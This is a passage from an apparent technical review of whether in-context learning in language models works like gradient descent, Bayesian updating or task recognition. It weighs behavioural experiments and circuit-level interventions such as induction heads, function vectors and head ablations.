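With 512 examples, fine-tuning became comparable to prompting with far fewer. A prompt with 512 demonstrations would not have fitted into LLaMA's context. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and draws on what it learned in pretraining. That is plausible, but the answer format may explain part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. They counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Guessing between RTE's two labels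 would score about 50%, so a score of 36% suggests that the fine-tuned model often produced neither, whereas a prompted model can copy the labels from its prompt.

These results bear on the fine-tuning claim much more than on the procedure claim. Training billions of weights on eight examples can easily cause overfitting, whereas a small inner model with good features could learn a lot from the same eight. Shen and colleagues tried to address this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, in the middle of the network or near its end, reasoning that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues places the inner model in the value matrix. But in that construction, the value matrix holds only the inner model's starting weights and stays fixed during the forward pass, while the updates take place in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part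 of the network that might serve as an inner model.

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Their inputs were pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the possible pairs into two classes, with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". They prompted Llama 3 8B with up to 200 examples per class and, separately, fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order.

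Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speed but made different errors. The prompted model tended to give a pair the same label as an example it had seen that shared a number with it. It also shifted the dividing line towards the diagonal, where the rule is simply which number is larger. Its answers fit a steeper line when the true one was at 30 degrees and a shallower line when it was at 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model did this less strongly. Fine-tuning made activations cluster by label from the middle layers on, while prompting kept more of the differences between inputs.

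Confavreux and colleagues conclude that models of this size do not perform literal gradient descent. Their results are strong evidence against the fine-tuning claim on this task, but weaker evidence against the procedure claim, because an inner model does not have to work on the raw numbers. If earlier layers compute which number is larger and pass the result on as a feature, an inner model trained on that feature by gradient descent would also lean towards the diagonal.

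Another of their results is harder to reconcile with fitting any inner model to the demonstrations. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave the next label in the alternation for every query, even for inputs that had the other label in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A next-token predictor would be expected to continue a pattern, but the pattern would not affect a least-squares fit, so the outcome claim fails on these prompts.

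### Dense weights

Shen and colleagues also object that the weights of real models look nothing like those in the construction. If inputs and answers each take up 4,096 entries of a vector, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices are zero, as are about 75% of those in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero weights in LLaMA and GPT-J.

However, the construction is only one of many sets of weights that do the same thing. Take tokens with one number $x$ for the input and one number $y$ for the answer. The constructed key and query matrix is the first of these:

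$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the network stores each token in rotated form, as $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(x+y,\ y-x)$. The second matrix turns this into $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(x, x)$, and the dot product of two such vectors is $x_i x_j$, as before. The second matrix has no zeros, and nothing in ordinary training favours the unrotated version, so counting zeros cannot show whether a layer takes gradient steps. A property that rotations don't change, such as the rank of the matrix, would be a better test.

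The same reply applies to Shen and colleagues' comparison of versions of GPT-J saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The model's weights kept changing over this period, while its in-context accuracy stayed about the same. Shen and colleagues infer that in-context learning does not depend on one specific set of weights. They are right, but the gradient-descent account doesn't require one either.

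They also ask how a model could learn the factor $\eta/N$ in the construction, since the number of demonstrations $N$ varies. The objection is fair for linear attention with fixed weights, but softmax attention largely avoids it because it takes an average, which divides by $N$ automatically.

In their conclusion, Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis and concede that the universal version they tested may be too strong. A version restricted to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations might be more reasonable, but they could not say what the restrictions should be.

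### Surprising sentences

The best behavioural evidence for something like gradient descent comes from a method used in psycholinguistics. The method is based on structural priming, which is people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. For example, English speakers can describe a gift with the double-object form ("Alice gave Bob a book") or the prepositional form ("Alice gave a book to Bob"). After hearing one form, they are more likely to use it in a new sentence about something else.

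Priming is stronger when the structure is unusual for its verb, which is called the inverse frequency effect. "Give" occurs more often in the double-object form, so "Alice gave a book to Bob" shifts later choices towards the prepositional form more than "Alice gave Bob a book" shifts them towards the double-object form. One theory explains this by error-driven learning, in which a less expected sentence causes a larger change in expectations. A rival theory holds that a recently used structure stays active in memory for a while, but this doesn't explain why less expected sentences have more influence.

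Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the effect in language models. They used 22 verbs and followed each priming sentence with 50 target sentences that shared no words with it. Both sentences appeared in both structures, for a total of 92,400 pairs. For each model, they first measured how strongly it preferred the prepositional form for each verb. They then put a priming sentence before a target sentence and calculated

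$$s = \frac{P(\text{prepositional target})}{P(\text{prepositional target}) + P(\text{double-object target})}.$$

If the inverse frequency effect is present, $s$ should fall as the priming verb's preference for the prepositional form rises, so the slope should be negative for both priming structures. When a verb prefers the prepositional form, a double-object sentence is surprising and should lower $s$ a lot, while a prepositional sentence is expected and should raise $s$ only a little.

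As a check, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on single priming sentences. Both slopes were negative, though only the slope for double-object sentences was statistically reliable. They then tested models with the priming sentence in the prompt. The table gives the slopes for sentences whose recipient is a pronoun, such as "me" or "them". An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below zero.

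| Model | Slope after a double-object sentence | Slope after a prepositional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.007 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.026 | −0.013 |
| GPT-2 large | −0.037 | 0.011 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.086* | −0.020 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −0.095* | −0.012 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.099* | −0.059* |
| GPT-3 | −0.078* | −0.078* |

Every model showed ordinary priming, but GPT-2 did not show the inverse frequency effect. Llama 2 showed it partly, and its 13-billion-weight version and GPT-3 showed it after both structures. When the recipients were nouns, the slopes for Llama 2 and GPT-3 were also negative, but every confidence interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect is clearer with pronouns because pronoun recipients are more common in the training text. The trend suggests that the effect grows with model size, but the three model families also differ in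 their training data.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models implicitly compute an error signal in the forward pass. Gradient descent would produce the effect. Suppose a model adds a general tendency $b$ towards the prepositional form to the log odds for every verb. If it gave a prepositional sentence the probability $p$, a gradient step on the log loss raises $b$ by $\eta(1-p)$. The increase is $0.1\eta$ for a verb with $p = 0.9$ and $0.8\eta$ for a verb with $p = 0.2$.

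But Bayesian updating predicts the same pattern. For example, a learner may be unsure whether the current text favours the prepositional form, which would raise the log odds of that form by 1 for every verb. In a text that favours it, the probability of a prepositional sentence would rise from 0.9 to 0.96 for the first verb and from 0.2 to 0.40 for the second. A prepositional sentence is therefore only weak evidence of such a text with the first verb, but stronger evidence with the second, where its probability doubles. A learner that starts at 50% would raise its belief to 52% in the first case and 67% in the second. The more surprising sentence thus has more influence even though the learner never computes a gradient.

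Zhou and colleagues borrow a premise from psycholinguistics, that only error-driven learning can produce the effect. The premise may be right if error-driven learning includes Bayesian updating, but then the effect doesn't favour gradient descent over Bayesian updating, its main rival. The effect does count against the idea that the model merely reactivates structures it has just read. The study is also correlational for verb bias, which a 2026 experiment manipulated directly. It doesn't test the outcome claim, because its prompts contain no input-answer pairs and it doesn't compare the model's predictions with those of a least-squares or ridge learner.

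### Regression problems written as text

The most direct way to test the outcome claim on a language model is to write a regression problem into its prompt. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) did this with 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt listed 50 demonstrations as plain numbers, followed by one more input whose output the model had to predict. They averaged the errors over 100 random problems.

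In one set of problems, the answer depended on only one of three input variables. The average absolute error was 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.12 for ordinary linear regression and 2.26 for GPT-4. Gradient boosting and random forests had errors of 2.58 and 5.32. Linear regression was not perfect because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimal places, which alone produces an error of about 0.12.

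Vacareanu and colleagues compare the sizes of errors, not individual predictions. But average errors of 0.14 and 0.12 mean that the two methods' predictions differ by at most 0.26 on average, and the answers were typically in the tens. So Claude 3 Opus came close to matching least squares on these problems, although nobody had trained it specifically for regression. This supports the outcome claim for one model on one simple kind of problem. GPT-4's errors were too large to support the same conclusion.

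The match doesn't show which method the model used. With only one relevant variable and no noise beyond rounding, a model could find the column that varies with the answers and calculate the ratio.

The models also did well on nonlinear problems. On a wavy curve that Vacareanu and colleagues designed to be unfamiliar from training, eight of the ten best methods were language models. On another nonlinear benchmark, Claude 3 Opus beat every standard method except linear regression with added polynomial terms. A linear inner model fitted to the raw numbers could not do this, so any inner model would need nonlinear features. However, the language models struggled when random neural networks generated the answers.

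A more specific test would compare a language model with gradient descent on the same prompts. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes such a test for TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model. They planned to give the model random linear problems and compare its squared error with those of one gradient step from zero and of GD++, the variant that fitted the deeper regression-trained networks. They also planned to try it on sine waves. They report no results for this comparison, so it doesn't provide evidence for or against the hypothesis.

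Researchers tested commercial models on a classification task with two clusters of points. The models often classified new points well but did worse when asked for the label of a demonstration that the researchers had hidden. That would be odd for a least-squares learner, because a hidden demonstration is the same as any other query, with one fewer example to learn from. However, the tests were small, and the pattern varied between settings.

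### Random and reversed labels

Changing the labels in a prompt tests whether a model learns from the pairing of inputs and labels. If the two labels of a classification task are coded as 1 and −1, the least-squares and ridge solutions are linear in the labels, so reversing every label reverses every prediction. Random labels should give the learner little information about how inputs relate to labels.

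Early results did not fit the gradient descent hypothesis. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. Accuracy depended more on whether the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. This suggests that the models mostly recognised a task they had already learned.

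Later studies qualified the finding. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo and colleagues, 2022) found that the importance of correct labels varies a lot between tasks and set-ups. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels and found that small models largely kept to the usual meanings, while large ones could follow the reversed labels. Pan and colleagues (2023) separated recognising a task from learning one, partly by replacing the labels with abstract symbols. Models were better at learning which symbol went with which inputs when they were larger or were given more demonstrations. The experiments with "Baz" and "Rud" confirm that language models can learn a pairing they could not have got from prior knowledge of the labels.

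*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) also gives theoretical support for recognition. It assumes that the pretraining data is a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that a model can then learn these tasks efficiently from a prompt. In this analysis, the demonstrations identify the task more than they teach it. This fits the results with random labels better than those with reversed labels, since tasks with reversed labels are presumably rare in ordinary text.

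A model that ignores reversed labels violates the outcome claim as stated for least squares or ridge regression. The procedure claim can still hold if the inner model starts from prior knowledge instead of from zero. For example, if the usual label for the input 1 is 1, the inner model starts at $w = 1$. If the prompt gives the label −1 instead, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 on half the squared error moves $w$ only to 0.8, and the prediction keeps its usual sign. The sign changes after seven steps. A small model that takes few steps would therefore keep to the usual labels, and a large one that takes many would follow the prompt. This matches the trend with size, but a Bayesian learner with a strong prior would match it too, and there is no independent evidence of how many steps a language model takes.

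### The martingale test

Evidence against gradient descent is sometimes read as support for the Bayesian account, but that account has problems of its own with language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it using data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. A Bayesian learner that treats the data as exchangeable must have the martingale property:

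$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) \quad\text{for every } k.$$

The learner's prediction for the next toss must equal its prediction for any later toss. If it makes up the tosses in between, its forecast must stay the same on average, because made-up data contains no new information.

Suppose a learner's prior and the tosses so far together amount to 3 heads and 7 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 0.3. If it generates a head as the next toss, the probability rises to 4/11, and if it generates a tail, the probability falls to 3/11. The average is $0.3\cdot\frac{4}{11} + 0.7\cdot\frac{3}{11} = 0.3$, as required. A learner that overreacted to heads, moving to 0.5 after a head but still to 3/11 after a tail, would average 0.34, and its forecasts would drift upwards as it updated on tosses it had generated itself.

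Falck and colleagues gave language models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a sequence of random data and had them continue it many times. They compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. Most models passed when given 50 coin tosses and asked to generate 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Failures became more frequent when the models had to generate 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were normally distributed numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

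A Bayesian learner should also become more certain at a known rate as it sees more data. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 did so too slowly, while GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to that rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of the evidence, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations fairly short for this reason.

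A more basic limit is that the test assumes the model treats the data as exchangeable. It would be reasonable for a model trained on text not to do so, because order usually matters in text. A Bayesian learner whose prior included alternating patterns and gradual trends could violate the martingale property while still updating correctly. The test therefore counts only against Bayesian learners that assume exchangeability, such as the one a statistician would choose for coin tosses.

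The failures also do not favour gradient descent. Suppose a learner estimates an average $w$ by online gradient descent, so that each new value $y$ changes $w$ by $\eta(y - w)$. If it draws $y$ from its own predictions, the expected value of $y$ is $w$, so the expected change is zero and the learner's average forecast would not drift either. The same holds for least squares, which here takes the mean of the data. A systematic drift in a language model's average forecast is therefore evidence against all of these learners, and so against the outcome claim.

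### Unfamiliar tasks with many demonstrations

With most text tasks, it is unclear how much a model already knew. To limit this uncertainty, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine formal tasks with artificial data. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros. Others were to decide whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves led out of a maze. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model.

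Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. When random words replaced the instructions but the demonstrations were intact, accuracy started low but nearly caught up as demonstrations were added. This is good evidence that the models learned something from the demonstrations and did not just recognise the task from its description. Niu et al. (2025) similarly conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

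Accuracy varied between tasks. With the best prompts, the four models averaged 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string. The average on recognising reversed strings was only 61%, and it covers fewer models because some runs exceeded the token limit. Simple methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours beat the language models' average on half the tasks. Accuracy also fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the demonstrations, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter defines learning as the ability to keep errors low under such changes, and concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one.

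In de Wynter's tests, shuffling the demonstrations made little difference to average accuracy. This is weak evidence for the order-independence that least squares requires. If shuffling turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, average accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. The result does not necessarily contradict that of Shen and colleagues, who measured something different and used eight demonstrations, while de Wynter used up to 100.

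In a further test, GPT-4o saw only demonstrations with negative labels, and its average accuracy stayed the same or rose. A learner that relied only on the demonstrations would answer "no" every time and score about 50% on a balanced test. GPT-4o's averages in the main experiments were between 43% and 58%, depending on the type of prompt, so the result does not show whether it did more than answer "no" every time.

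De Wynter did not compare the models' individual predictions with those of a least-squares or ridge learner, so the study doesn't test the outcome claim directly. But its results limit what an inner model could be. No linear function of the individual digits can tell whether a string has an even number of zeros, yet GPT-4o reached 90% on this task with its best prompt. If GPT-4o used a linear inner model, earlier layers must have supplied a feature close to the answer, such as whether the count so far is even. Fitting the inner model would then be trivial, and gradient descent, least squares and a simple search for matching demonstrations would all give the same answers.

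## Circuits and causal interventions in pretrained language models

Besides studying a language model's answers, researchers can remove or edit parts of the model and see how this affects its in-context learning. Most of this work concerns attention heads that copy from earlier text, and vectors that determine which task the model performs.

### Induction heads

If a story mentions "Tilda Brook" and the word "Tilda" appears again later, an induction head makes "Brook" more likely as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Brook" also contains the information that "Tilda" came before. At the second "Tilda", the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies the token there, "Brook".

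*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's probability. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, at the same time as a sharp improvement in the use of context. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of context. They propose that related heads, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones, do most in-context learning in large models. They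 describe their evidence as causal for small attention-only models and correlational for large ones. They measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a task from demonstrations.

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head is a special case of in-context gradient descent. After the earlier head copies each token to the next position, each position holds a token and its predecessor. This pair can serve as a demonstration, with the predecessor as the input and the token as the answer. One gradient step from zero then gives a sum of the answers weighted by $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$. If token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, this weight is 1 for a matching token and 0 for any other. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the step therefore returns $2B + C$ for the final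 A. An induction head that attends equally to the three matches returns $(2B + C)/3$, which is the same apart from the learning rate.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on regression prompts with inputs and answers in separate tokens. The network matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring token. This is consistent with the first layer copying information between neighbouring tokens and the second taking a gradient step, but the researchers call the findings preliminary.

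The algebra is right, but it covers a case in which gradient descent, least squares and a simple lookup table all give the same answer. If the inputs are perpendicular and each token always has the same successor, one gradient step with the right learning rate fits every pair exactly and leaves no errors to correct. A gradient step and an induction head differ when the model already gives the right continuation a high probability. The gradient step then changes little because the error is small, but an induction head, as defined, need not copy any less. Finding induction heads in a language model is therefore not evidence that it computes errors.

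*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that, in classification prompts, the heads retrieve the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query, but only some heads compare the features relevant to the task. More than half of the induction heads did not favour the correct labels, and most heads copied labels almost at random. The useful heads compute a similarity-weighted vote on the label, which could equally be kernel smoothing or a single gradient step on learned features.

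### Task vectors

An inner model has to be fitted to the demonstrations before it can answer a query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether language models separate these two stages. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the whole model. Their hypothesis is that

$$T([S,x]) = f\big(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without looking at the demonstrations again. They point out that the regression papers assume a known space of parameters for gradient descent to work in, and they set out to find such a space in language models.

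Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a $\theta$ that doesn't depend on the query, they replaced the query with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and used the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer as $\theta$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and overwrote the activation at the arrow with $\theta$. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20%.

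In another test, they left the demonstrations for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different one. When the demonstrations were of giving the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalization task, LLaMA capitalized the letter 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers thus relied mainly on the vector, although they could still attend to the demonstrations.

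These results are good evidence for the two stages, but the vector $\theta$ could be either a fitted set of weights or a label for a task the model already knows. It looks more like a label, because when Hendel and colleagues converted the vector for French-to-English translation into token probabilities, the top tokens included "English", which had not appeared in the prompt. They do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector, and they studied only simple tasks with one-token answers.

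### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that carry this kind of information. For each head $a$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over many prompts for the task, which gives $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the labels of a prompt so that its demonstrations no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with $\bar a^t$, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

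$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the effect is 0.15. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector.

They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French, counting only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations.

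| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to trigger a later computation rather than contain the answer. The results do not depend on one way of choosing heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also extracts function vectors, but selects heads by how far their output departs from their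 average behaviour.

A function vector is an average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to one set of demonstrations. Its success therefore shows that the model has a reusable internal state for a task such as "give the antonym", but not that the model fitted anything to a particular prompt. The model could have learned all six tasks in pretraining.

### How demonstrations combine

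*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that each demonstration in a prompt contributes a small signal and that the function vector is approximately the sum of these signals. One gradient step from zero also adds up a separate term, $y_i x_i$, for each demonstration. But a Bayesian learner does something similar, since each demonstration adds its own term to the log probability of every possible task. The models also paid more attention to demonstrations that made the task clear than to ambiguous ones, whereas a plain gradient step on the average loss gives every demonstration the same weight.

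*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like one representative demonstration, made by combining those in the prompt. This would be consistent with a single gradient step. In the running example, the demonstrations have answers 2 for $(1,0)$ and 5 for $(1,1)$. Multiplying each input by its answer and adding the results gives $(7,5)$, and one demonstration with input $(7,5)$ and answer 1 gives the same total. At the same learning rate, a single step from zero therefore has the same result for both prompts. Task vectors also emerge in small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression, according to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), so finding one does not rule out an inner model.

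Some tasks have no single task vector. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a vector made from three or more demonstrations worked as well as real demonstrations on a knowledge task, but left the model close to chance (50%) on a task of sorting items into two categories. The paper proposes that the label words in the prompt each carry part of the rule. A model might then have to rely on individual demonstrations when no familiar task fits, but that would be as consistent with comparing the query with them as with fitting weights.

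The closest match to an inner model with an adjustable parameter comes from a study of addition. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five demonstrations of a rule that adds a fixed number $k$ between 1 and 30, such as "12 → 17" and "40 → 45". The query alone gives no clue to $k$. With the demonstrations, accuracy was 87%. Without them, function vectors built from 33 heads brought accuracy to 85%, and vectors that took information about $k$ from only three of these heads brought it to 79%. Replacing the outputs of those three heads with averages that did not depend on $k$ reduced accuracy on prompts with demonstrations from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three other heads chosen at random made almost no difference.

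The heads also corrected mistakes. If the signal from one demonstration was wrong, the signals from later ones often pointed in the opposite direction to the error. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model does more than average the demonstrations. Online gradient descent on a rule $y = x + b$ would behave similarly, since each demonstration changes $b$ by $\eta(y - x - b)$, which lowers $b$ if it is too high. But any method that keeps a running estimate can correct it. The correction here also passes from one demonstration to the next, not from layer to layer as in the procedure claim.

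A related experiment uses sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) replaced activations in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and traced the off-by-one behavior to attention heads in a few late layers. Some act at the answers in the demonstrations, and others at the final equals sign, where they may write the instruction to add one. A model that starts from ordinary addition and learns from its errors would need the difference between the given answer and the normal answer, which here is 1. The experiment shows where this information travels, but not whether the model obtains it by subtracting its own prediction from the given answer.

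### Removing heads

Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors had been rival explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% for each. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were correlated, however, so a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads.

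The researchers then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Because of the correlation, they repeated the test while leaving the top heads of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

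The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. They reduced this bias by choosing and testing heads on separate tasks. They attribute their conflict with Olsson and colleagues to the use of different measures. On the measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

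During the training of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, to the ordinary training text. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and compared them with control models trained on ordinary text alone with the same amount of computation. The repeated sequences increased induction activity, but few-shot results on standard benchmarks barely changed (at best 24.3 against 24.2 for the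 largest model). On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best without the repeated sequences.

Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more active without making the model depend on it. They chose which heads to remove by induction score alone, so some of the damage may come from heads that also carry function vectors. So even if every induction head performed a gradient step, these steps would explain little of the few-shot learning that Yin and Steinhardt measured in the larger models.

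### Editing verb bias and an error signal

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, searched three Llama models for the source of the inverse frequency effect, in which surprising sentences have a greater influence. They reported detailed results for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and 40 layers, and found no qualitative difference in the two smaller Llama 3 models.

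They used the 22 verbs and two forms, double-object and prepositional, from their behavioural study. To make a steering vector for one verb and one form, they put several sentences with that combination in a row, recorded the activation at the verb of the last one, and averaged over ten such sequences. They then added the vector to the activation at the verb of a new sentence, with no other sentences before it, and measured how much the model preferred each form.

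Vectors from layer 15 onwards reproduced ordinary priming for every verb. Those from prepositional sentences made the prepositional form more likely, and those from double-object sentences made it less likely. Vectors from layer 10 did not do this reliably.

Next, they edited verb bias, which is how strongly the model prefers the prepositional form for a given verb, on a scale from 0 to 1. They reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions and fitted a regression that predicts the bias from the reduced vector $z$. The smallest change to $z$ that moves the prediction from $\hat\eta$ to a chosen value $\eta^*$ is

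$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta^* - \hat\eta}{\|\beta\|^2}\,\beta ,$$

where $\beta$ holds the regression coefficients. (Since bias is limited to values between 0 and 1, they apply the formula on a transformed scale.) With $\beta = (3,4)$ and a desired increase of 5, for example, the change is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

With the original vectors, verbs that favoured the prepositional form pushed new sentences further towards that form. This relation reversed when the researchers changed each bias $b$ to $1-b$, and disappeared when they gave every verb the same extreme bias. The edits worked as early as layer 5, long before the vectors produced reliable priming. This is strong evidence that the model represents verb bias as a graded quantity and that this quantity affects its choice of sentence structure.

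However, with the original vectors, prepositional sentences had more influence when their verb already favoured that form, the opposite of the inverse frequency effect.

Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for an error signal in the vectors. They defined it as $e = b - c$, where $c$ is 1 after prepositional sentences and 0 after double-object ones. For a verb with a bias of 0.8, the error is −0.2 after the expected prepositional form and 0.8 after the surprising double-object form. They edited $e$ by the same method, either reversing its sign or setting it to −1 or 1 for every verb. Edits from layer 15 onwards shifted the model's preferences by graded amounts, as error-driven updating predicts. Edits in earlier layers had no significant effect, although the form of the priming sentences could already be decoded there.

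They conclude that the vectors contain an error-like signal that researchers can manipulate, but that adding a vector to a new sentence doesn't make the model use this signal as error-driven learning would. They limit the negative result to vectors extracted in this way. They took activations only at the verb, before the model has seen which form the sentence takes, and their method would miss information not encoded linearly. They caution that information about the form of the priming sentence dominates part of the error signal, and that the edits are not a full account of error-driven learning.

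The evidence that the model computes an error is weaker than it may appear. If a linear readout can recover both $b$ and $c$ from a vector, another can recover $b - c$, even if the model never computes the difference. The edits to $e$ first work at the layer where the form of the priming sentences starts to influence the model's choices, so they may work by changing the model's representation of that form. The absence of the inverse frequency effect is ambiguous too. A vector taken at the verb "give" contains the model's usual preference for "give" as well as anything it learned from the earlier sentences, and this preference alone would produce the observed relation.

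Zhou and colleagues suggest that the missing part of the learning may resemble the low-rank weight updates that Dherin and colleagues describe. But the identity behind those updates holds for any context and any weights, so it does not predict that surprising sentences have more influence.

### Concept subspaces

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, connect these interventions to regression. They assume that the true weights of all tasks lie in one low-dimensional subspace, so that $w = U\beta$, where $\beta$ has only a few entries. They prove that a ridge learner's prediction then splits into a regression on those few coordinates and a remainder that depends on how the parts of the input inside and outside the subspace are correlated. They say this theorem about ridge regression doesn't prove how a transformer works, but they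 use it to predict that a small part of a language model's activations carries most of the information about the task.

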